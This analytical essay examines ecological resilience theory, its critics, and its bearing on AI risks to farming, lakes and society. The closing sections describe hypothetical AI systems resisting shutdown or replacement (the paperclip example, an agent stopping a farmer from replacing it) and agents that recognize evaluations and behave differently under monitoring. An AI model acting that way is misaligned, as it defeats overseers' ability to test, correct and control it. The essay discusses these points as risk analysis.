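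Pérez-Ortiz also favours methods that avoid catastrophic failure over those that do best on average, and concedes that this may reduce efficiency. For example, a strict phosphorus limit might cost a district €1 million a year, while a loose one costs nothing unless the lake's threshold is lower than expected, when it causes €8 million of damage a year. If the chance of a low threshold is 5 percent, the loose limit has an expected cost of €0.4 million a year, so a system that minimizes average cost would choose it. A "minimax regret" rule instead minimizes the most that a choice could fall short of the best one. The strict limit can fall short by €1 million and the loose one by €7 million, so a system using this rule would choose the strict limit. The district would then pay €1 million a year for protection that it has a 95 percent chance of not needing, which is reasonable if the 5 percent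 is little more than a guess but wasteful if the estimate is good.

Pérez-Ortiz argues that every choice of goal already contains assumptions about the system, in response to AI researchers who would object that mapping whole systems is not their job. Pérez-Ortiz also cites a 2026 review of 25 generative AI projects in low- and middle-income countries, where teams kept finding that one problem led to others. This suggests that developers need a wider view, but it does not show that formal mapping leads to better results.

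*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* makes more conventional recommendations. Galaz and colleagues ask governments to set water-efficiency standards for data centres, require companies to use only renewable energy, and make hardware producers responsible for electronic waste. They ask companies to address problems other than carbon, such as deforestation and ocean acidification, and philanthropies to pay for independent audits. Like the report's chapter on risks, the recommendations leave out ecosystem resilience. They also propose no limit on how much of a landscape one automated system may manage.

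### Design rules from ecology

None of these proposals derives a set of rules for building and using AI from the ecology of lakes and reefs. The table gives five such rules, with the closest published idea for each. The last column is inference and goes beyond what the researchers have proposed.

| Rule | Closest published idea | Inferred application |
|---|---|---|
| Keep several independent models | An expert told Schön and colleagues that diversification strengthens resilience | Cap the share of a region's farmland that one model may manage |
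| Preserve manual skills and local knowledge | Galaz and colleagues want AI to augment expertise, including local knowledge, not replace it | Have farms practise working without the software |
| Monitor slow variables | Pérez-Ortiz wants teams to monitor effects on the whole system | Decide when to withdraw software by measuring soil and sediment |
| Build in breaks between networks | Galaz and colleagues ask what would make farm infrastructure resilient, and leave the question open | Give each machine a safe setting for when it loses its connection |
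| Test in small areas first | Pérez-Ortiz treats every deployment as provisional | Start with everything that drains into one small lake |

Planned withdrawal may come too late, because switching off the fertilizer software may not clear water that has already turned murky. Under the rule about slow variables, an agency would measure the nutrient load and the phosphorus in the sediment, which would allow it to act years earlier.

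Small trials can also mislead. If ten farms out of a thousand each spread 30 kilograms per hectare too much, the average across the region rises by only 0.3 kilograms, and nobody will see a change in the lake. A trial that covers every farm around one small lake would reveal the combined effect. The lake might not recover if the trial went badly, so the agency should choose one that the region could do without. Even then, the drought that matters most might not occur during a five-year trial.

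Preserving skills will often conflict with the reason for buying the software. One expert in the German study said that waste workers have knowledge of their local rubbish that a central model can't easily match. Another said that some plants buy robots because they want to "get rid of people".

Breaks between networks also have drawbacks. The robotics company offers to keep a customer's data separate, but that customer's robots then miss out on what the shared model learns at other plants. A farm that disconnected completely would miss the update that fixed its fertilizer advice. A safe default setting avoids most of this loss because the farm stays connected on ordinary days.

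### Who pays for the spare model

Spare capacity usually costs one person money and protects somebody else. Suppose each of a thousand farms could keep a second, independent advisory service for €300 a year. If all of them did, the yearly chance of a regional failure costing €50 million would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent. The region would spend €300,000 a year and save an expected €500,000. But a single farm's subscription would save the region only about €500, of which the farm itself would get 50 cents, so no farmer would pay €300 for it.

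Someone would therefore have to require farmers to pay or pay on their behalf, for example through a levy on all farms, a charge on the dominant supplier or public funding. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* recommends that public agencies invest in shared computing and give local communities access to independent AI expertise, which could support smaller suppliers. It doesn't estimate the cost. Galaz and colleagues described the underlying problem in 2021, writing that developers have little incentive to follow environmental principles if others bear the cost of the damage.

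Building separate models may be cheaper than expected. The robotics company first tried to make a single model for all sites and found it very costly. It now adapts or rebuilds models for each site, and one person can sometimes make a reasonably good one in a week. But if one company builds all the models with the same method, they may share the same mistakes.

Even separate teams can make the same errors. In an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Opening data to everyone, as both the German assessment and *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* recommend, would help small companies compete but could make shared errors more likely if they all trained their models on the same soil survey. A cap on any one model's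 share of farmland would achieve little unless the regulator also checked whether the alternatives made different mistakes.

Safety standards discourage diversity, because testing is expensive and it is cheapest to test one system thoroughly. Suppose a model has a fault that shows up on one field in 300. With 1,000 field trials, the chance of missing the fault is about 3.5 percent. If an agency splits the same trials evenly among five models, each with its own such fault, the chance of missing any particular fault rises to about 51 percent, while the chance of missing all five is still about 3.5 percent. On a fixed testing budget, diversity would therefore leave far more farms with a faulty model on average, without making it any less likely that every farm has one.

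The AI Act adds to the pressure on developers to build similar products, though it doesn't require them to. According to the European Parliament briefing, the law presumes that a high-risk system complies if it follows the official European standards, so developers have good reason to follow them. A standard could leave room for different models by setting a maximum error instead of prescribing a method.

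For fertilizer, at least, an agency can reduce the conflict by reusing trial results. Once strip trials have shown the right nitrogen rate for a field, the agency can score any number of models against it. Testing all five models on the same 1,000 fields would bring the chance of missing each fault back down to 3.5 percent. The agency would have to keep some of the results secret, because models trained on them would pass the test and share the faults it misses.

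## Objections to resilience thinking and how far they reach

Critics have challenged resilience thinking for nearly twenty years, mostly without AI in mind. Some find the term "resilience" too vague. Others say that the approach overlooks power, that governments use it to make people put up with harm, or that ecosystems rarely have the thresholds it assumes. These criticisms seriously weaken some claims about AI but hardly affect others.

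### A word with ten meanings

Brand and Jax (2007), in *Focusing the Meaning(s) of Resilience*, accept that ecologists can use "resilience" precisely, by measuring how far a slow variable is from the value at which the ecosystem shifts. But they count at least ten approaches to resilience, and think the word has become a "boundary object", a term that lets groups work together although each means something different by it.

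Brand and Jax argue that scientists who use the concept of resilience must be able to specify what it refers to, decide whether a particular state is resilient, and assess how resilient it is. Their example is a 2005 paper on marine regions that listed leadership, international aid, social networks and an end to civil unrest as components of resilience, along with ecological diversity. It is hard to say whether a coast has all of these, or how much of them it has. Brand and Jax also warn, citing the word "sustainability", that people who agree on a term but mean different things by it may be hiding a conflict.

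They proposed a strict concept of resilience for ecological science and a looser one, "social-ecological resilience", for work across disciplines. They wanted to keep the vague meaning because it helps ecologists talk to economists and officials.

Folke, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Resilience Thinking*, defend the wider use of "resilience". They point out that many disciplines treat fishing or pollution as something that hits an ecosystem from outside, which puts the manager outside the system too. That is a good reason to study people and ecosystems together, but it doesn't require one word for everything that helps them. A better way to deal with the vagueness is to ask "resilience of what, to what?", as Stephen Carpenter and colleagues had already done in the title of a 2001 paper.

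"General resilience", the capacity to deal with unforeseen events, can't fully answer that question. According to HELSUS, the University of Helsinki's sustainability institute, the philosopher Henrik Thorén argues that the concept obscures how a particular system works and may lead people to act on a flawed understanding of it.

Automated irrigation shows why this matters for AI. Suppose one year in five is dry, and the software cuts a district's crop losses in those years from 30 percent to 10. But a long network outage, which used to do no damage, now destroys 20 percent of the crop. If such outages come once in twenty years, the average yearly loss falls from 6 percent to 3. If they come once in five years, it stays at 6. In both cases the district has become more resilient to drought and less resilient to outages, and calling it more or less resilient in general would add no information.

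The one-equation lake model passes all three of Brand and Jax's tests because it specifies the clear state of one lake, a pulse of phosphorus, and how large a pulse the lake can absorb. A statement such as "AI erodes the resilience of the biosphere" passes none of them until someone names the function, the disturbance and the amount. The term "systemic risk" has a similar problem because European law, the Stockholm researchers and the German Informatics Society each define it differently, so people who agree to oppose it could still regulate different things.

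### Who decides

Cote and Nightingale (2012) accept that ecologists can extend resilience to society only within limits, and see the theory's treatment of social change as its main weakness. They argue that power and competing values are part of how a social-ecological system develops and functions, so a researcher who adds them afterwards as outside influences misses how the system came to be the way it is. They also want researchers to ask whose knowledge counts in describing a system.

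Olsson, Jerneck and colleagues (2015), in *Why resilience is unappealing to social science*, attribute the problem to the theory's basic concepts, including "function". The function of grazing fish on a reef is fairly uncontroversial, but landlords and tenants may disagree about the function of a land market, and a researcher who assigns it one takes a side. A researcher does something similar by using "self-organization" to describe an outcome that somebody planned and paid for. Olsson and colleagues would prefer to use several theories side by side rather than one that tries to unify the sciences.

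Thomas Hahn and Björn Nykvist, both linked to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, tested the charge that resilience research ignores people's intentions. The Centre's *Who's got the power?* (2017) describes their review of 183 papers from 2011 and 2012, when the harshest critiques were appearing. A third of the papers treated adaptation as something people do deliberately, with strategies of their own. The charge is therefore not true of the whole field, but it could still be true of much of it.

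Hahn and Nykvist's second count supports the critics more than the centre's headline suggests. Of 798 papers published from 2001 to 2015, only 44 mentioned "power" in the title, abstract or keywords, while 198 mentioned some form of "transform". A keyword search is crude, since it would miss a paper on a quarrel over fishing rights that used other words and include one on hydroelectric power. Hahn and Nykvist say that both topics were becoming more common "at least in absolute terms", but that could be true just because the field was growing. Their most useful suggestion is to define adaptability as the capacity of actors to avoid regime shifts that they themselves consider undesirable, which means a reader has to ask which actors are meant.

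More recent work gives these questions more attention. Three of the nine main messages in Global Resilience Partnership's *Resilience Science Must-Knows* (2025) concern negotiating trade-offs, giving people agency and correcting imbalances of power. An essay published by rethink.earth names people, poverty, power and place as the main subjects that social scientists have brought to the field. It would therefore be out of date to say that researchers leave power out, although including it as a topic doesn't show that they analyse it well.

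A diagram of the links between farms, sensors and AI models can be accurate and still omit why those links exist. A thousand farms might all use one fertilizer model, either because farmers tried several and chose the best, or because the company that makes their tractors locked the yield data so that only its own service could read them. The diagram and the risk of shared error are the same in both cases, but a law that opened the data to competitors would do a lot in the second case and very little in the first.

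Galaz and colleagues discussed companies in 2021, including how machinery firms might use farm data to charge farmers different prices. Galaz later complained that discussions of AI and sustainability ignored power and politics, and Earth alignment, which he helped develop, includes the requirement that AI should not concentrate power. He has therefore answered the general objection about power and politics. The work mostly lacks detailed cases showing which firm set a program's default goal, what the dealer earned from it, and who could have refused.

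### Learning to live with the damage

Some political critics object mainly to how governments use resilience theory. In *Genealogies of Resilience* (2011), Jeremy Walker and Melinda Cooper trace the idea from Holling's ecology into finance, security and disaster planning. Holling had criticized managers who tried to hold nature at a steady maximum yield. Walker and Cooper argue that his ideas later became a way of governing through permanent crisis, and that these ideas fit easily with the economist Friedrich Hayek's view of markets as complex orders that no planner can master.

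*Resilience as Embedded Neoliberalism* (Joseph, 2013) argues that resilience policies move responsibility from the state to individuals, who are supposed to be informed, prepared and adaptable. *From Resilience to Resourcefulness* (MacKinnon and Derickson, 2013) adds that officials and experts usually decide what resilience means for a place, which must then adapt to economic forces it didn't create and can't control. It suggests that communities should instead seek "resourcefulness", meaning the resources and knowledge to pursue their own aims. *A social theory of resilience* (Mckeown, Bui and Glenn, 2021) gives a Marxist version of the objection, in which talk of resilience rose because the market-centred order was in crisis.

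Resilience researchers reply that their theory includes transformation. Folke and colleagues name it as one of three central aspects, alongside resilience and adaptability, and researchers have long recognized that a bad state can be resilient. Someone using the theory properly would not advise a town to get used to a murky lake. The reply is right about the theory, but it doesn't answer Joseph's point about policy, because a ministry can adopt preparedness without transformation.

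Walker and Cooper also suggest that resilience thinking absorbs any criticism made of it. This has some merit, and the new chapters on power could be an example. But if critics call resilience researchers blind to power for omitting such a chapter and accuse them of absorbing criticism for adding one, nothing the researchers do can count in their favour. The resemblance to Hayek also proves little, because the location of a phosphorus threshold doesn't depend on whether the people who cite it favour free markets.

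The political objection applies most directly to advice about backups and manual skills. Suppose the maker of an irrigation controller could add a safe default setting for €200,000, while teaching 1,000 farmers to run their pumps by hand would cost €400,000. Both would prevent the same losses in an outage. A programme for "farmer resilience" would choose the training, at twice the cost, and the maker would pay nothing. Making the maker liable for lost crops would give it a reason to add the default. Some farmers should still know how to run the pumps by hand in case the company goes bankrupt, but teaching them would take a much smaller programme.

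On the whole, the published proposals are less open to this objection because they don't mainly ask farmers to adapt. Galaz and colleagues direct most of their demands at companies and governments, and Schön and colleagues want independent checks before release.

### Are there thresholds at all?

The ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues (2020) raised the most damaging empirical objection. They reasoned that if thresholds are common, the thousands of experiments and field comparisons ecologists have already published should show signs of them. They gathered 36 meta-analyses, each combining many studies of one pressure such as warming, fertilizer or fishing, which gave them 4,601 measured effects.

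Most effects were log response ratios, the natural logarithm of the value under pressure divided by the value without it. If plants weigh 100 grams in an undisturbed plot and 50 grams in a warmed one, the ratio is 0.5 and its logarithm is about −0.69. Hillebrand and colleagues ordered the effects by the strength of the pressure and ran three tests.

| What the test looked for | Meta-analyses in which it appeared, out of 36 |
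|---|---|
| Responses that change as pressure rises | 23 |
| A change in how widely the responses vary | 8 |
| Responses that fall into separate groups | 0 |

Only three of the eight cases in the second row appeared to show a new kind of response above a threshold: land use and mammals, warming and corals, and fertilizer and soil microbes. When the researchers pooled all the data, variation rose clearly only in the top 3.5 percent of the range of pressures, where treatments were severe enough to transform almost any system. Small pressures sometimes had very large effects, which challenges the view that staying below a threshold is safe.

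The tests could easily miss thresholds, though. If 100 lakes each flip suddenly from clear to murky, but at loads spread evenly between 1 and 2, then 25 are murky at a load of 1.25 and 50 at 1.5. The average declines in a straight line although no single lake does. With perfect measurements the murky and clear lakes would still form two groups, but differences between lakes and studies blur them. When Hillebrand and colleagues tried their methods on simulated data with known thresholds, moderate noise was enough to hide the thresholds.

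Four researchers, three of them at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, took this up in a published reply. They said that there is good evidence of thresholds in many individual ecosystems, and that data pooled from different places can't overturn it. They also argued that people can set safe limits without knowing exactly where a threshold lies, and that in some experiments people took less of a shared resource simply because they knew a threshold existed.

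Hillebrand's group answered that journals rarely publish a case study that found no threshold, so a list of positive cases doesn't show how common thresholds are. The people in those experiments had also been told that a threshold existed, which managers of real ecosystems seldom know. Limits also tend to become targets, as when governments set fishing quotas near the top of the recommended range and farmers use as much pesticide as the rules allow. Inside Biodiversity's *Can We Detect Tipping Points in the Biosphere?* quotes Hillebrand as calling it "the wrong way of thinking" to sort biodiversity into above and below a threshold.

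Spake, Barajas-Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting thresholds of ecological change in the Anthropocene*, do not doubt that important ecological thresholds exist, but say that nobody knows how common or predictable they are, partly because the answer varies with the area, the period and the statistical method. A proposal to keep forest on at least 40 percent of the land, for instance, would probably protect too little in some regions and too much in others.

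Ecologists disagree about whether even shallow lakes have two alternative stable states. One study looked for them in 2,986 summer averages from 902 lakes in Denmark and North America. If the states were real and lasting, averaging over several years should have separated the lakes more clearly into two groups. Instead, with five-year averages, a single relationship with nutrients explained over 80 percent of the variation in algae. Removing fish also helped less than the early successes had suggested, since lakes that stayed rich in nutrients typically became turbid again within five to ten years. However, *Dispelling doubts about an influential theory* (2024) argues that alternative equilibria are common in shallow lakes, drawing partly on data from Germany. Because the question is open, a lake that flips at a precise nutrient load and stays murky for decades is best regarded as one possible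 kind of lake. The one-equation model also allows for lakes that change smoothly.

Abrupt loss can also occur without a self-reinforcing loop. *Clustered warming tolerances and the nonlinear risks of biodiversity loss on a warming planet* describes communities in which many species have similar heat limits. If ten species can live at up to about 30 degrees, a small rise from 29.9 may remove them all. Unlike a loop that continues by itself, this risk stops growing when the warming stops. Researchers can also estimate it from the species' limits before a shift occurs.

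### Fertilizer without a tipping point

How much of the case about AI remains if ecosystems mostly change gradually? The shared fertilizer model can be recalculated on that assumption. Let damage to a river rise with the square of the nitrogen that reaches it, so that each extra kilogram does more harm than the last but nothing ever flips. Average damage is then proportional to:

*m*² + *v*

Here *m* and *v* are the mean and variance of the nitrogen lost per hectare. Suppose the average loss is 60 kilograms and any error in the recommended rate changes the loss to the river by the same amount. Ten correlated advisory services with a typical joint error of 16 kilograms then give *m*² + *v* = 3,600 + 256 = 3,856. One shared service with a typical error of 18 kilograms gives 3,600 + 324 = 3,924, which is less than 2 percent worse. But if the advice is also 15 kilograms too high on average, *m*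 rises to 75 and the damage increases by more than half.

If change is gradual, a shared bias is still serious, but errors that are correlated without being biased hardly matter. This weakens the argument for keeping many models, and a regulator would do better to check whether the dominant model recommends too much fertilizer.

This objection weakens the claims about tight control more. The models in which smoothing led to collapse all had thresholds built in, and the usual early warnings also depend on one. An algorithm that monitors yields can still let phosphorus build up unnoticed, but without a threshold the town would have more time to correct it. A three-year quarrel over misinformation would mean three more years of pollution in the lake, but perhaps not decades of murky water. The objection doesn't affect the claims about cascades in power grids and computer networks, because the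 branching rule has its own critical point, at *R* = 1, and the evidence for it comes from outages.

### Software can be copied and a lake can't

Another difficulty comes from treating AI systems as though they were ecosystems. Engineers can return a faulty program to last week's version and send the correction to every user, but nobody could do the same for the sea urchins that disease killed on Caribbean reefs. How quickly a system recovers from a disturbance, which Holling thought a suitable measure for engineered devices, is therefore a fair measure of resilience for much farm software.

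Copying also changes the argument about diversity. If every model is equally likely to contain a fault, one shared model and ten separate ones expose the same number of farms on average. The average harm then depends on how soon someone finds and fixes the fault. This favours the shared model, because a single correction reaches everyone, but only if someone can find the fault, which yield data may not reveal. Ecosystems also produce variety through evolution and migration without anyone paying for it, whereas somebody has to pay for a second model.

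These differences count against arguments that draw conclusions about software from its resemblance to farm fields. Hedden and Raghavan criticize one such argument, the comparison with crops. A similar argument applies the adaptive cycle to AI companies. A forest accumulates dead wood and then burns, but this is no reason to expect an AI company to collapse after a period of growth, and predicting such a collapse requires evidence about companies.

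However, many claims in the Stockholm work don't depend on software resembling an ecosystem. When a program recommends too much fertilizer, nitrogen and phosphorus run off into a lake. An engineer can fix the program overnight, but three seasons of excess phosphorus may already be in the sediment. This argument applies ecology only to the lake, and the risk arises because the lake recovers much more slowly than the program.

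### Working with the companies

The political critics would expect a technology company that supports resilience research to influence it, and DeepMind helped fund and write the 2025 report on AI in sustainability science. Galaz still called for more regulation the same year. An effect on the choice of subject would be harder to see, because a report on how scientists can use AI is unlikely to cover which uses should stop.

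The publicly funded German assessment was more critical of AI and called for stricter controls. That fits the suspicion, but the assessment also had different authors and a different subject, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of funding. Refusing all cooperation with companies would also hinder research, because they hold the data that outsiders need to measure how many people see a falsehood or follow a recommendation. Researchers seeking such data could publish their questions in advance and insist on the right to publish any result. A study of a Google product on those terms would be better evidence of independence than a general call for oversight.

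### What could turn out to be false

Much of the work says that AI "may" or "could" do something, which no single counterexample can refute. For example, "automation could simplify farmland" is consistent with fields growing, shrinking or staying the same size. A testable version would be that fields on farms that automate grow at least 5 percent more in ten years than fields on similar farms that don't. Galaz and colleagues were right to list simplification as an open question, but the later papers that cite them for the incentive to simplify have not turned it into a prediction.

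The table shows what each mechanism rests on and how much of it needs ecological thresholds.

| Mechanism | Main support | If ecosystems change gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice from poor or unsuitable data | Experience with AI systems and farm data | Little changes |
| Errors shared through one model | Statistics and tests of language models | A shared bias still matters, correlation much less |
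| Control that neglects slow variables | Ecosystem models, forests and fire | Damage builds up, but sudden collapse is unlikely |
| Cascading failure | Records of outages | Little changes |
| Simpler landscapes | An argument about incentives | Diversity may decline slowly |
| Misinformation that delays action | Experiments on persuasion | Delay costs less |
| Technological autonomy as a trap | Expert judgement and a comparison with animals | The cost of leaving can still rise |

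The objection about power applies to every row, because none of these mechanisms determines who profits from it or who could stop it. This objection changes the remedy more often than the risk. The objection about vagueness weakens the last row most, because nobody has specified which human needs are at stake there. Without a measure of how hard it is to leave, the argument about technological autonomy depends on the comparison with seabirds that eat plastic, and so does any forecast of when people will be trapped.

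## Gradual degradation, sudden catastrophe, and what this work adds to AI risk research

Most of the harms that resilience researchers describe would not end civilization. People usually get through serious losses such as a murky lake or a month of empty shelves. Much of the research on AI risk concerns far worse outcomes. Its best-known accounts are acute, meaning that a single event leads to catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping human control or someone using a model to build a weapon. In chronic accounts, small harms accumulate until society can't cope with a shock that it would once have survived. Lakes can deteriorate in a similar way, which raises the question of whether resilience researchers can teach AI researchers anything they don't already know.

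### Two paths to an existential catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause humanity to die out or permanently lose its potential to thrive. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt and usually caused by a superintelligent system. In the standard illustration, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips stops people from switching it off and takes every resource it can, because both help it make more paperclips. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

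Kasirzadeh's argument for the accumulative path has four steps. Many different AI systems cause local disturbances in the economy, politics and the military. Because these three domains depend on one another, the disturbances spread. Feedback then amplifies them, as when citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Once a system is close to a threshold, a modest disturbance can change it abruptly. None of these steps requires superintelligence, so preventing a takeover would not be enough to prevent an existential catastrophe.

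She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has worn away trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrustful citizens riot, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

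The argument shows that such a path is possible. Its weakest point is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but trade and travel recovered, partly because of the same connections. The scenario also relies on a very large shock, a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, so it explains how a weakened society would handle a huge attack more convincingly than how small harms alone could cause its collapse.

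Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative path is less plausible than the decisive one. Even if she is right, the two paths may not be equally likely. She recommends computer simulations to test the idea further.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and mentions stabilizing feedback, but she gives it almost no role in her scenario. An ecologist would start with stabilizing feedback, because locating a lake's threshold requires measuring what keeps the water clear. In society, such feedback might include strikes, lawsuits, elections and customers who leave.

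Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect advanced AI to ruin them may revolt before it arrives. Such a revolt could keep harm from accumulating further, or it could be the shock that makes society collapse.

### Harm without a culprit

AI researchers were looking beyond single causes well before this debate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, criticized the habit of sorting risks into misuse and accidents. They proposed a structural perspective, in which researchers examine how AI changes the incentives people face, for example by making a competition more winner-take-all. GovAI's summary of the article mentions nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country builds an AI system that tracks submarines perfectly. A rival that fears losing its submarines now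 has a reason to strike first, even though nobody has misused the system and it has not malfunctioned.

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort society-wide harms into six types by who is accountable for them. The first type covers harms for which nobody in particular is accountable, which they illustrate with a fictional "production web". Managers adopt AI assistants that gradually take over their jobs, and companies that keep human workers lose out to faster, cheaper rivals. Automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing eventually trade mainly with one another. By the time people agree that these firms no longer serve them, they depend on the firms for basic needs, and the firms are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch and Russell compare such harm to traces of lead in food, which build up in the body even though no single meal seems dangerous.

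In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why institutions might let this happen. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of economic output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, companies would need fewer workers and governments would depend less on taxing them. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live off sources such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens.

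They also argue that a remedy in one area can weaken people's position in another. If the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people will have money to spend, but they will depend on a government that no longer depends on them. In a mild version, people stay rich while losing influence over what the economy produces. In an extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Either can happen without any AI system seeking power.

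In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) examined what academics mean by systemic risk. They searched three databases, narrowed 1,781 results to 86 documents, and identified 13 types of risk and 50 sources of risk. They concluded that systemic risks usually resemble climate change more than sudden events. This conclusion describes the literature, since they did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible. They also used the European Union's broad definition of systemic risk, so their types range from warfare to harms to animals.

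The most recent *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, still treats loss of control as something that happens between people and machines. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), the report describes the problem as AI systems operating outside human control.

The table compares the main accounts with the resilience work.

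| Account | What is at risk | How the harm arises | Time scale | Evidence | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive accounts | Humanity's survival or potential | One very capable system pursues a harmful goal | Sudden | Theory and thought experiments | Central control of advanced AI |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative path | Civilization | Many disruptions weaken linked institutions | Years to decades | A systems argument and a scenario | Monitoring in each sector, with shared data |
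| Critch and Russell's production web | Resources that people need to live | Automated firms stop depending on people | Gradual, then irreversible | A fictional story and historical comparisons | Regulation like that of food and drugs |
| Kulveit and colleagues' disempowerment | Human influence over society | Institutions stop needing human work | Gradual, with no dates | Economic reasoning and history | Measuring and protecting human influence |
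| Resilience work on AI | Ecosystems and the people who rely on them | Shared errors, narrow control, cascades | Minutes for outages, decades for lakes | Good on ecosystems, thin on AI's effects | Diversity, slow variables, backups |

### Ideas that AI researchers already had

The AI accounts mention ecosystems mainly as something that gets harmed. In Critch and Russell's story, automated firms use them up. Kasirzadeh's analysis covers the economic, political and military systems but leaves out farms and water. In the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues, the environmental category consists of effects such as climate change and pollution. Resilience researchers also treat ecosystems as a cause of further harm. If a fertilizer model pushes a region's lakes past a tipping point, towns lose drinking water, residents blame the council, and the next joint decision becomes harder. Tracing such effects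 adds to the AI accounts, though researchers have better evidence for single links in that chain than for the whole chain.

The concept of slow variables adds less to AI risk research. The lead example already contains the idea of damage building up behind normal appearances, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that economic growth could mask people's loss of influence. They suggest tracking labour's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. Resilience science offers a way to choose among such measures, by asking which of them changes the size of shock the system can absorb. Ecologists can sometimes calculate this for phosphorus, but nobody knows whether there is a labour share below which voters lose their influence over a government. Kulveit and colleagues list the search for such thresholds as an open question.

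This work adds least on response diversity, because AI researchers had already considered similar ideas. Algorithmic monoculture is among the 50 sources of risk in the taxonomy. Critch and Russell point out that a bot can harmlessly persuade one person to spend lunch in Central Park, but a million copies doing the same would cause a crush. They want AI systems to account for how many copies are running. Chin and colleagues use "requisite variety", the cybernetic principle that a controller needs enough different responses for the disturbances it may meet. Response diversity is a stricter test, since models from ten companies provide none against an attack that works on all ten.

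AI risk researchers were also already familiar with cascades. A 2018 article by Matthijs Maas on "normal AI accidents", which Uuk and colleagues included in their review, applied Perrow's theory to AI three years before the Stockholm paper did.

The remaining concept is hysteresis, which can make a change harder to reverse than to prevent, as in the lake. AI researchers often write about irreversible change instead. Critch and Russell compare humanity with ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else and have to protect the trees. Hysteresis is a less bleak and more useful concept because it allows for reversal and lets researchers ask how difficult that would be.

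For example, suppose a company can replace its planning staff with AI for €2 million, and weighs costs and savings over four years. It will switch if the AI saves more than €0.5 million a year. Rebuilding the department later would cost €10 million, so the company will switch back only if the AI has become more than €2.5 million a year worse than the staff were. Between those two points, the company keeps whatever it has. A regulator who waited for companies to correct their own mistakes could wait a long time, and keeping a small human department might be much cheaper than rebuilding a whole one.

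A system's dependence on its history can also protect people. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that rentier states are a poor guide to what would happen in countries with established democratic institutions. But oil did not replace Norway's police, soldiers and officials, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of the work these groups do.

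### Who has read whom

The 2021 paper by Galaz and colleagues has 376 citations in Scopus and is one of the 86 documents in the taxonomy Kasirzadeh co-authored. She doesn't cite it in her article on existential risk, however, and neither do Kulveit and colleagues. The similarities come at least partly from shared sources. Kasirzadeh and the Stockholm researchers both cite Helbing's article on globally networked risks, and she also cites research on tipping points by Scheffer and other ecologists.

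AI researchers have sometimes borrowed terms from ecology without using the ecological theory behind them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control in nearly the same words as Kasirzadeh, as disruptions that weaken "systemic resilience" until a critical event, but its example is about people losing their jobs and being unable to afford basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues go further by calling for research on "ecosystem alignment" that might draw on systems ecology. However, their ecosystem consists of people, institutions and AI systems, so anyone pursuing this research will have to show that such a society behaves like a lake in the relevant ways.

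Researchers in the two fields have more contact than the citations suggest. Seth Baum, for example, co-wrote the 2021 paper, and another of its authors, Brian King, later wrote about AI in farming with researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Schön and colleagues cite the Stockholm paper and the taxonomy side by side. The Earth Commission's *Commissioners among authors of global risks report* describes a report, co-written by Earth-system scientists, that examines AI in military decisions along with climate change, biodiversity loss, weapons of mass destruction and asteroids. Covering these threats in one report is a start, but finding out how one of them changes another is harder.

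### An AI that doesn't hold still

Between 2007 and 2020, investors put $8.5 billion into the kind of farming, forestry and aquaculture technology covered in Galaz and colleagues' 2021 paper, according to a summary by co-author Baum. By comparison, Schön and colleagues cite a projection that training a single leading model could cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The 2021 paper describes AI as software that predicts or recommends something, which still fits a fertilizer service or a fish feeder but not the agents of late 2026. These agents work for long periods with little supervision and do a growing share of the research that produces their successors.

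The most important omission is the possibility that such a system may act on its own goals. A misaligned agent might try to stop a farmer from replacing it, whereas a fertilizer model trained on the wrong soils will only give bad advice. Lake ecology doesn't prepare regulators for this, because pollutants such as phosphorus don't change their behavior to get around regulations.

Deception can also undermine remedies such as testing in a small area first, which assumes that a system will behave the same way after the trial as during it. According to Chin and colleagues, Meta's 2026 safety policy lists the ability to recognize an evaluation, and to behave differently under monitoring, among the capabilities that could contribute to loss of control. An agent with these abilities could manage a small test lake impeccably and then act differently across a region. A longer trial wouldn't solve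 this, so the regulator would need methods from AI safety research, such as examining the model's internal workings.

Rapid growth in AI capability makes long field studies less useful. If a developer replaces its model every six months, a five-year trial will outlast ten versions, and its results will apply to a product nobody uses any more. AI that does AI research could shorten the interval further. Ecologists are used to systems in which the danger comes from slow changes and the technology changes little during a study. Advanced AI may cause harm before anyone has collected a second summer of data.

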